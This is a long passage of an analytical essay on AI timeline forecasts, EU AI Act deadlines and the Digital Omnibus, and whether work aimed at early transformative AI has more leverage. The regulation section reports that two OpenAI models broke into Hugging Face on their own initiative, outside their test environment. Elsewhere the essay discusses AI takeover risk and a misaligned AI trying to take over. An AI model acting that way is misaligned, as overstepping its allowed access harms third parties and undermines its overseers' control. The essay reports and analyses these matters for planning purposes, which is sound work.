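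The group used several methods. Extending recent improvement in research taste (roughly, the skill of knowing which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how the group treats uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group also selected the runs of its full simulation of AI progress in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. It moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth since May than most of the runs had shown.

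All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on Anthropic's data from the same short period. The straight-line method is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, since it needs the recent pace to continue but not to accelerate further. But the authors decided which inputs were plausible partly by using the simulation, which they had fitted to METR's estimate of AI's contribution. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. They do not yet know with any confidence why it was wrong.

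The forecasts had already changed earlier in the year. The spring and summer updates dealt mostly with an easier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April medians, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August medians.

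| Forecast made in | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (median and 80% interval) | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

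The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change in November was larger than the difference between the dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland did not expect even the Automated Coder until 2030, so his forecast for the harder milestone has moved by at least two years in three months. Forecasts should change with new evidence, and METR's was important, but a forecast that can move this far on one assessment could move a long way again, possibly in the other direction. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened between 2023 and early 2026.

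The group's record before November was mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. Even so, progress was much faster than a conventional forecaster would have guessed in 2025. By November, they judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

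Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts wrongly equate performance on benchmarks with performance on real work. Many of them rely on the length of the tasks AI can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Naam compared projections from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

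This is a serious objection to forecasts based on task length. The AI Futures Project had already added other methods in August, partly because it did not know what task length would amount to full automation of coding. Its November forecast relies more on the measured pace of research. That pace could double even if AI handled only short tasks, as long as people could break their work into such tasks and check the results. But people would still be doing part of the research, so the AI would not yet be a superhuman researcher, which has to work without them.

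Others who accept METR's findings draw more cautious conclusions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Informed people with access to the same public assessment still disagree by several years, which supports Ord's case for a broad distribution.

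### Automated research, powerful AI and a changed society

Most of these forecasts concern automated AI research, which is not yet transformative AI. An AI that can do an AI company's research might quickly produce AI that can do almost everything else, or it might run into obstacles. Even AI that could transform society would not do so until people used it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the step from automated research to far more powerful AI. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Whether this cycle speeds up or fades depends on how much is lost at each step. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that better AI provides more labour than he had believed. They also count against the view of some economists that a shortage of compute would already cancel out any gain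 from extra labour, though a shortage could still limit the gains later. Davidson therefore shortens his timelines considerably but raises his estimate of the probability of a runaway acceleration only moderately, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

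In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with people who expect rapid transformation mainly about the other step, from powerful AI to a changed society. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think such delays could be shortened, and they want researchers to ask whether drug testing itself could be faster and institutions to reform. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

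Kapoor and his co-authors also question how close automated research is. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their result fits METR's finding that AI was not yet making major contributions to training entirely on its own. The two groups disagree mainly about how long that will remain true.

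Kapoor and colleagues' argument that institutions slow AI adoption works best for changes that need many people's cooperation. A hospital has to decide to use an AI system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator. A criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need anyone's permission, and neither would a misaligned AI that tried to take over. Slow institutions could therefore delay the benefits of advanced AI by many years while delaying its worst dangers much less. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slow adoption for safety, and they call for more work on society's resilience.

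### Which date matters for regulation

Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The most important date for an AI Office evaluator who tests models for loss of control is the last one on which her findings could still change what a company does. This might come before the point of no return, because a company that has automated its research could build several generations of models internally while she is still testing the one it released.

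If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of social change, the official who writes guidance on sexual deepfakes may have years of useful work left after AI first becomes capable of transforming the world. Her guidance helps as long as people can make and share such images and be harmed by them, and as long as courts and regulators still function. A superhuman AI researcher would not end any of that, and better image generators could make the guidance more useful. An AI takeover would end the value of her work, along with everyone else's.

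The questionnaire that a city must complete before it uses AI to allocate housing benefit becomes obsolete when cities stop making decisions this way, which could be long after AI can replace the whole benefits office.

Many of the forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown. Suppose, hypothetically, that a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance that governments or companies will intervene and prevent it. Her overall forecast should be 48% (0.8 × 0.6). This correction matters particularly to governments, since they are among those who could intervene.

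### How much probability to put on each period

A planner who doesn't know which forecast to trust could average the AI Futures Project's November forecast and Ord's distribution, with equal weight on each. The midpoint of the project's range is a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028. Ord's 80% interval starts in 2029, so he gives less than 10% to the same period. The average is between 25% and 30%. Ord also puts about half of his probability after 2038, so the average gives those years at least about 25%.

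This calculation is rough because the milestones differ (Ord's requires AI that is already doubling the rate of technological progress) and equal weights are only one possible choice. METR's assessment came out after Ord published his figures, and it is a good reason to move some probability from later years to earlier ones. It is a weaker reason to rule out the later years, because METR's estimate is uncertain, its cause is in dispute, and the step from automated research to transformative AI may take longer than expected. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord examined in March, gave a 24% chance to dates after January 2037.

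The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the first premise. Transformative AI may well arrive within five years, and it is reasonable to think this more likely than not. It is also reasonable to put the chance of arrival before 2028 at about one in four, and the chance of arrival after the mid-2030s at a fifth or more. AI may have changed the world beyond recognition by late 2028, when the deepfake guidance is due to take effect, but the official has at least as much reason to expect that people will still need protection from deepfakes.

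## How long regulatory work takes to have an effect

The second premise of the argument for neglect is that near-term regulatory work mostly takes effect after transformative AI arrives. Anyone can test this for a particular project by comparing a probability distribution over arrival dates with an estimate of how long the work takes to have a first effect.

### The discount for arriving too late

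Suppose a project produces all its value at once, *L* years from now, and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If *F*(*L*) is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by then, the project keeps this share of its value:

1 − *F*(*L*)

Ord used this reasoning to decide whether to write another book. He allows about five years to plan the book, find a publisher, write it and publish it, including at least another year for it to influence anyone. He puts the chance of arrival within that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 1 − 0.2 = 80% of its value. He used to think there was no time for another book, and now believes he overrated that argument.

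The result looks worse under a forecast that puts half the probability before the end of 2027, roughly the middle of the AI Futures Project's November range. A book begun in December 2026 takes effect in December 2031, so it keeps at most 50% of its value. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives in the four years after 2027, given that it has not arrived by then, the book keeps 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Someone who puts 90% of her probability before the end of 2031 should count only a tenth of the book's value.

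The book may still be the author's best option even if it loses 60% of its value. It still beats a project that pays off immediately if it would be more than 2.5 times as valuable without the time pressure (1 ÷ 0.4). On Ord's forecast, it only has to be 1.25 times as valuable. Ord points out that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

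### Benefits that come year by year

A rule does some good in every year it applies, so each year needs its own discount. If the rule would produce benefit *b*(*t*) in year *t*, its expected total benefit is the sum of *b*(*t*) × (1 − *F*(*t*)) over all years.

The table compares two rules that each produce one unit of good a year, counting their benefits from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. One rule is already in force. The other needs three years of drafting and negotiation, so it applies from the start of 2030. Ord's 20% is spread evenly over the five years. The other forecast has 50 percentage points in 2027 and 2.5 in each later year, which matches the book example.

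| | Rule already in force | Rule that applies from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if AI never arrives | 5 units | 2 units |
| Expected benefits on Ord's forecast | 4.5 units (90%) | 1.7 units (84%) |
| Expected benefits with half the probability before 2028 | 2.6 units (51%) | 0.9 units (43%) |

The existing rule loses a smaller share because it does some of its good early, when AI is least likely to have arrived. Under the shorter forecast, the chance that AI has arrived averages 25% in 2027, so that year's unit counts for 0.75. But most of the difference between the two rules comes from the three years of drafting, which would remove three units even if AI never arrived.

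On the shorter forecast, a project keeps 47.5% of its value if it takes effect at the end of 2028 and 40% if it takes effect three years later. Someone who believes this forecast has a strong reason to prefer work that takes effect within months, but much less reason to prefer work that takes effect in two years to work that takes effect in five. The Commission official's deepfake guidance, which takes effect in two years, keeps 47.5% of its value on this forecast and 92% on Ord's.

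These figures describe the rule as a whole, while an official should count only the part of its benefits that she adds.

### The AI Act's record

The AI Act shows how long the process can take. The dates below come from the European Commission and the European Parliament's research service.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
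| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| The AI Office can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 64 |
| High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 80 |
| High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 88 |

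Someone who wanted protection from biased hiring software in April 2021 will have waited 80 months for the AI Act to provide it. If work on a new law started today and took as long, the law would keep about 73% of its value on Ord's forecast and 36% on the shorter one, assuming both forecasts continue at the same pace after 2031. So for new legislation, the second premise is plausible on a short forecast and mostly false on a broad one.

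It is much less plausible for people who work on the AI Act now. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems start to apply in 12 months, and they keep 96% of their value under Ord's forecast and 50% under the shorter one. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it during the negotiations, and it now applies more than two years earlier than the high-risk rules in the original proposal. People who argued for the chapter therefore waited less than the 52 months in the table, so adding rules to a bill already under negotiation can be much faster than starting a new law.

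The dates can also make the lag look shorter than it is. The AI Office could not enforce the general-purpose duties during their first year. According to Orrick, a stand-alone high-risk system on the market before December 2027 falls under the new duties only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that rarely updates its hiring software could therefore keep selling the old version without meeting the new duties, while one that rebuilds its software around each new AI model would come under the rules much sooner.

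### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU delayed the high-risk duties by amending the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and 12 months for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the general-purpose duties or the start of enforcement.

The official reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name. Standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate and robust, into procedures a company can follow and an inspector can check. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who would be their single point of contact for supervision, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,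 an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Companies had also pressed for more time. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters, in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, that the proposal followed pushback from large technology companies. Niestadt (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that business representatives asked for later dates, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for them. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Company pressure and missing standards are compatible explanations for the delay, since the lack of standards was a real obstacle and also gave companies a good argument for more time.

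The Commission originally wanted the duties for stand-alone systems to apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the date at December 2027. Companies now know when to be ready, but the standards could again be late, because the standards bodies had published only one of them by October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If she is right, many companies will face much the same difficulties in December 2027.

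The amendment passed quickly, a little over seven months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. As Niestadt records, the Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March. They reached a deal on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated that EU laws in the 2019–2024 term took 17 months on average when Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, and 39 months when they needed a second. The AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to publication.

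Several things made the Omnibus unusually easy to pass. It postponed duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones. Legislators gave the file "utmost priority" because the August deadline would have taken effect if they had done nothing, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Commission skipped a separate impact assessment on the grounds that the changes were technical, which some stakeholders disputed, and its call for evidence lasted only four weeks.

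However, the Omnibus also added the ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, which was not among the main changes in the Commission's proposal. The ban took effect less than 13 months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. So the EU can write a new prohibition and bring it into effect within about a year when a large majority wants it and a suitable bill is already going through the legislature. The next law may not be as fast, and legislators can also delay or weaken a rule in seven months.

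### Work from fastest to slowest

How long work takes to have an effect depends more on the kind of work than on whether it counts as regulation. The table gives a rough lag for five kinds of work and the share of its value each would keep if it started today. The lag for a new law is the 17-month average for adoption plus an assumed 18 months of preparation.

| Kind of work | Basis for the estimate | Lag | Kept on Ord's forecast | Kept with half the probability before 2028 |
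|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | First requests after enforcement powers began | 3 weeks | Over 99% | 97% |
| Guidance | Impact-assessment questionnaire, from draft to compulsory use | 1 year | 96% | 50% |
| New law | Average time to adopt, plus preparation | 3 years | 88% | 45% |
| New regulator under a new law | AI Act, from proposal to enforcement by the AI Office | 5.3 years | 79% | 39% |
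| Technical standard | EU average | 6 years | 76% | 38% |

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests protect people only once a company changes what it does or officials act on the answers, so the full delay is longer than three weeks. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has up to four months just to tell a national authority whether it will act on a complaint about an AI system. Still, this work can matter even to someone who expects transformative AI next year.

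Guidance and codes of practice take months. The public can comment on the draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments until 15 January 2027. The Omnibus gives the Commission until August 2027 to explain how the high-risk rules fit with existing product law, and until September to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. Organisations can adopt voluntary codes quickly. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to the code on labelling AI-generated content. But codes have limited legal effect, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give them general validity through binding acts.

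Standards have more legal weight, because a company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to comply with the law. But standards take years to produce. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. That is still faster than the European average of six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). By October the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. At the average pace, a standard requested today would arrive in late 2032.

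A standard can therefore take longer than the law it supports, although people usually think of legislation as the slow part. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would restrict practices such as manipulative website design. The Commission took two years to reach a proposal after a 2024 review found that existing consumer law was becoming less effective against these practices. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. If they need the average 17 months, they will adopt it around April 2028, and companies will then need time to prepare. However, the proposal would save some time later. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposal would replace a directive, which every country has to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly.

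New institutions cause a different kind of delay, because a regulator may exist in law long before it can do its job. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society advise the Commission, elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure in November 2026. That was more than two years after the law entered into force.

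An official with short timelines has a good reason to move from working on standards to sending information requests. But the AI Office could send its requests within three weeks only because other people had spent more than five years on the law that allowed them. If everyone with short timelines in 2021 had avoided slow projects, nobody in Brussels would have had the power to send those requests in 2026.

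### What earlier law is worth after AI arrives

All these calculations assume that a rule becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives. To relax that assumption, let *s* be the rule's yearly value after arrival as a share of its value before. Each year's benefit then gets this weight:

1 − (1 − *s*) × *F*(*t*)

On the forecast with half the probability before 2028, if *s* is zero, the rule already in force keeps 51% of the value it would have over the five years if AI never arrived, as before. It keeps about 75% if it remains half as useful after arrival, and its expected value rises to 149% if it becomes twice as useful. If the rule does harm after arrival, *s* is negative, and at −0.5 the rule keeps only about 27%.

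Powers to deal with dangerous AI are the most likely to become more useful, because nobody can legislate in the middle of a fast crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect within days. If legislators had started on those powers only after the break-in, the powers would not have taken effect until about March 2027, even at the pace of the Omnibus.

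This argument supports finishing and enforcing rules more than proposing new ones, since a power that is still in draft when the crisis comes is of little use. Regulators also need people who can use the power. Before officials restrict a model's access to the market, they have to understand what it did, and a unit of 36 people might have to do that while the developer is already training a successor.

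Rapid change can also make a law obsolete. The AI Act needed a new chapter between its proposal and its adoption, and a new prohibition within two years of entering into force. On the day the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* about whether the act's rules can protect consumers who use AI agents. For example, a ban on misleading buttons does little for someone whose agent does all her shopping without looking at a screen.

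Specific rules tend to become obsolete sooner than broad ones. A power to demand documents works for almost any model, while a questionnaire or a technical standard may describe systems that nobody uses any more. Sibony and colleagues note that the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission supplement it through delegated acts, more detailed rules that do not have to go through the full legislative procedure. Legislators who expect rapid change could pass broad powers early and leave more of the detail to delegated acts. Companies would then be less certain about what the law requires, and officials would have more power, which they could use badly.

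## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives soon

A planner can use the payoff lag to judge whether work will pay off in time, but how much the work achieves may also depend on when AI arrives. One more safety researcher could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives in 2027, when few people are prepared for it, and much less if it arrives in 2045, when thousands of others may be working on the same problem. The third premise of the argument for neglect is that this pattern holds in general, so that effort to prepare for early arrival has more leverage.

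To value a plan, multiply its leverage in each timeline (the expected impact of a unit of effort if that timeline is the true one) by the probability of that timeline, then add up the results:

value = (*p*₁ × leverage₁) + (*p*₂ × leverage₂) + …

How much good an effort does depends on the plan and the person as well as on when AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Lobbying for emergency powers does 10 units of good in the early case and 2 in the late one, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. Training young lawyers does 1 unit of good in the early case and 4 in the late one, so its expected value is 3.4. Lobbying is slightly better, even though training does twice as much good in the likelier case. But someone with few political contacts, whose lobbying would do only 4 units of good in the early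 case, would do more good on average by training lawyers.

### When work on a future risk counts most

In 2014, most experts expected human-level AI around mid-century. Ord therefore argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people should spend the next decade building up skills, money, influence and a larger community, and leave most of the specialised research for later. He described people as nearsighted about time, so someone working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution. He thought specialised research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done nearer the time, whereas an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work because recruits would find further recruits. His main reservation was that some research has to start early because it must be done in sequence,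 like building the floors of a skyscraper.

This advice changes if AI may arrive next year. Recruits would have no time to recruit others, and researchers can see fairly well which companies and methods they would have to deal with. One of Ord's first readers also pointed out a reason to do research sooner. If AI could arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after the first 20 years, then a researcher working today contributes a much larger share of the total if AI arrives in 10.

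Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned that thought into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work people put in. Each doubling of the work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so one more year of research adds ten times as much to a total of 100 years as to a total of 1,000. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that:

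value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = relative probability × relative relevance × relative scarcity of work

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

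A second version of the model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, so a field that is 1% larger now stays 1% larger. The boost is then equally useful whenever AI arrives, and late AI regains most of the advantage it gets from being more likely. With the median estimates, this version gives 0.66, which favours late AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions and leaned weakly towards more work on early AI.

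The estimates varied so much that the direction of the result depended on whom he asked. In the first version, the product of all the lowest estimates is about 0.1, and the product of all the highest is about 150. His "early" period also ran until 2035, so it grouped scenarios that people now treat as opposites.

### Forethought's three scenarios

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare what the world would be like if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, dates people argue about today.

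In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first. Better software drives a rapid jump in AI's abilities, most governments and industries have adopted little AI, and there is no binding international agreement on it. The AI safety field has plenty of money but no time to spend most of it. By 2035, China may well be ahead, some of today's leading companies may have fallen behind, and governments will have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety field will have had almost twenty more years to learn and save, though it may struggle to find good uses for its money. MacAskill and Taylor also expect that the later automation comes, the slower progress will be afterward, which would give institutions more time to react.

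They distinguish two ways of improving the long-run future:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
- trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

The value of reducing one risk depends partly on what else goes wrong, but people who argue about leverage tend to look only at how much risk they could remove. For example, preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictatorship follows, and a better constitution is worth nothing if AI seizes power.

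To compare the value of the future across scenarios, MacAskill and Taylor assume that almost all of that value depends on reaching a nearly ideal outcome, and they estimate the probabilities of four conditions for reaching one. Each probability in the table assumes that AI has not taken over and that the conditions in the rows above it are met. Each cell lists Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

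| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values, and groups with different values cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
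| Value of the future (the four multiplied together) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and 1.93 times as much as in the 2045 one. On MacAskill's figures, the ratios are 1.54 (0.068 ÷ 0.044) and 1.58. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her second ratio to about 1.75 without changing the order of her scenarios.

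The break-even point for work against a takeover follows directly. Let *r*₂₀₂₇ and *r*₂₀₃₅ be the reductions in takeover risk that someone could achieve in each scenario. On Taylor's figures, her leverage is higher in the 2027 scenario when

*r*₂₀₂₇ × 0.21 > *r*₂₀₃₅ × 0.27, or *r*₂₀₂₇ ÷ *r*₂₀₃₅ > 1.29

So if she could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario, or 1.54 on MacAskill's figures, to justify focusing on 2027. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the threshold doubles to about 2.6 or 3.1 points. If she thinks 2035 is half as likely, the threshold falls to about 0.65 or 0.77, and she should focus on 2027 even if she could reduce the risk somewhat less there.

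MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in these numbers. They first expected the future to be worth more if AI arrived later, but changed their minds after accounting for China's better chance of winning a later race. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured 2027. The table supports this, since most of 2035's advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection, where the evidence is thinnest and Taylor calls her own entries "illegible guesses". They consider the method more important than the result.

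MacAskill and Taylor give no figures for trajectory impact, but they tentatively recommend focusing on later scenarios, perhaps 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. The size of this advantage is limited because a probability cannot exceed one. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% in the early scenario, it can be at most 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as high in a later one. The comparison also depends on how much anyone could improve the future in each scenario, which MacAskill and Taylor are unsure about. People will understand the problems better by 2045, but the AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies now and would lose much of its influence if governments or Chinese developers took over AI development.

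### Why workers and funders get different advice

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject, and can start immediately, exceed the break-even point. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule gives a rough check. Forethought says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Suppose that work on takeover risk has always grown by 20% a year and will keep doing so. If people do one unit of work in 2027, they did 5 units in all the years before. The total reaches 6 by the end of 2027 and about 26 by the end of 2035. An extra unit done in 2027 therefore raises the chance of success about 4.3 times as much in the early scenario. The ratio is 2.1 with 10% growth and 6 with 25%, so it exceeds 1.54 in each case.

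Money is harder to use quickly, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If a funder can find good uses for only a quarter of an extra million euros by the end of 2027, the ratio of 4.3 falls to about 1.1, which is below both break-even points. Forethought adds that a slower transition might give funders a period when they could pay for human-level AI researchers that remain under human control. A funder could add thousands of these without recruiting anyone.

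The advantage also disappears for people whose main contribution is to attract others. If the field stays larger by the same proportion as it grows, as in the second version of Cotton-Barratt's model, their work reduces risk equally in both scenarios. They should then give more weight to the 2035 scenario, because the future is more valuable in it. A university lecturer who introduces students to AI policy should therefore plan for a later date than an official who already inspects models, even if they agree on the forecast.

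### The case for aiming at early arrival anyway

When Ord published his case for broad timelines in 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of AI research being fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. He argued that scenarios in which AI arrives soon are neglected and riskier, and that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed. He also argued that people think more practically about things that are close.

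Early arrival can account for most of the takeover risk even if it is less likely than late arrival. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of takeover, and a 70% chance of arriving late, with a 10% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 0.12 of a total takeover risk of 0.19, or 63%. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, calls this the firefighting argument and observes that it works for people who think the overall risk is fairly low. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to lose if AI arrives soon has reason to concentrate instead on the scenarios where humanity has a chance.

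Both cases follow if effort raises the chance of success along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A small extra effort then has an effect proportional to risk × (1 − risk), which is 0.25 when the risk is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% and about 0.05 when it is 95%. Higher risk therefore increases the effect of extra effort only until the risk reaches 50%.

Trevor Levin quantified the argument in the newsletter Multiplier. He asked when people will make the decisions that matter most, not when AI will reach some level of ability. Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution for the timing of those decisions, and Levin then gave work in the earliest period three times the normal leverage and work in the last period a third of it.

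| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The result depends almost entirely on the multipliers. Without them, the period after 2036 matters most, even for someone who expects automated AI research around 2031. With milder multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, the four periods have nearly even shares of 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%. Levin says his multipliers may be entirely wrong. He adapted them from a 2024 staff survey at the funder Coefficient Giving, which asked a slightly different question. He also relies on Greenblatt for the distribution and most of the arguments, so the two do not independently support the premise.

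Delaney weighs a similar list of reasons and slightly favors planning for early arrival. He suggests planning for the date by which one sees roughly a 30% chance of arrival. That date is about 2033 for Ord, based on interpolation between the points he has published, and about 2029 on the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord examined in March. People who accept Delaney's advice can therefore still plan for quite different situations.

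How neglected early arrival is also depends on who else is working on it. In Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord described his community's focus on early AI as "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". Levin is not sure that the AI safety field's division of effort is far from the one implied by his numbers. If Ord is right, by Cotton-Barratt's logic the next person in that community may have more leverage by working on a later scenario. Ord does not think most politicians or citizens share this bias. In a government ministry where nobody has thought about AI arriving in 2028, the first official to do so could have a lot of leverage.

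### Whether short-timeline work transfers

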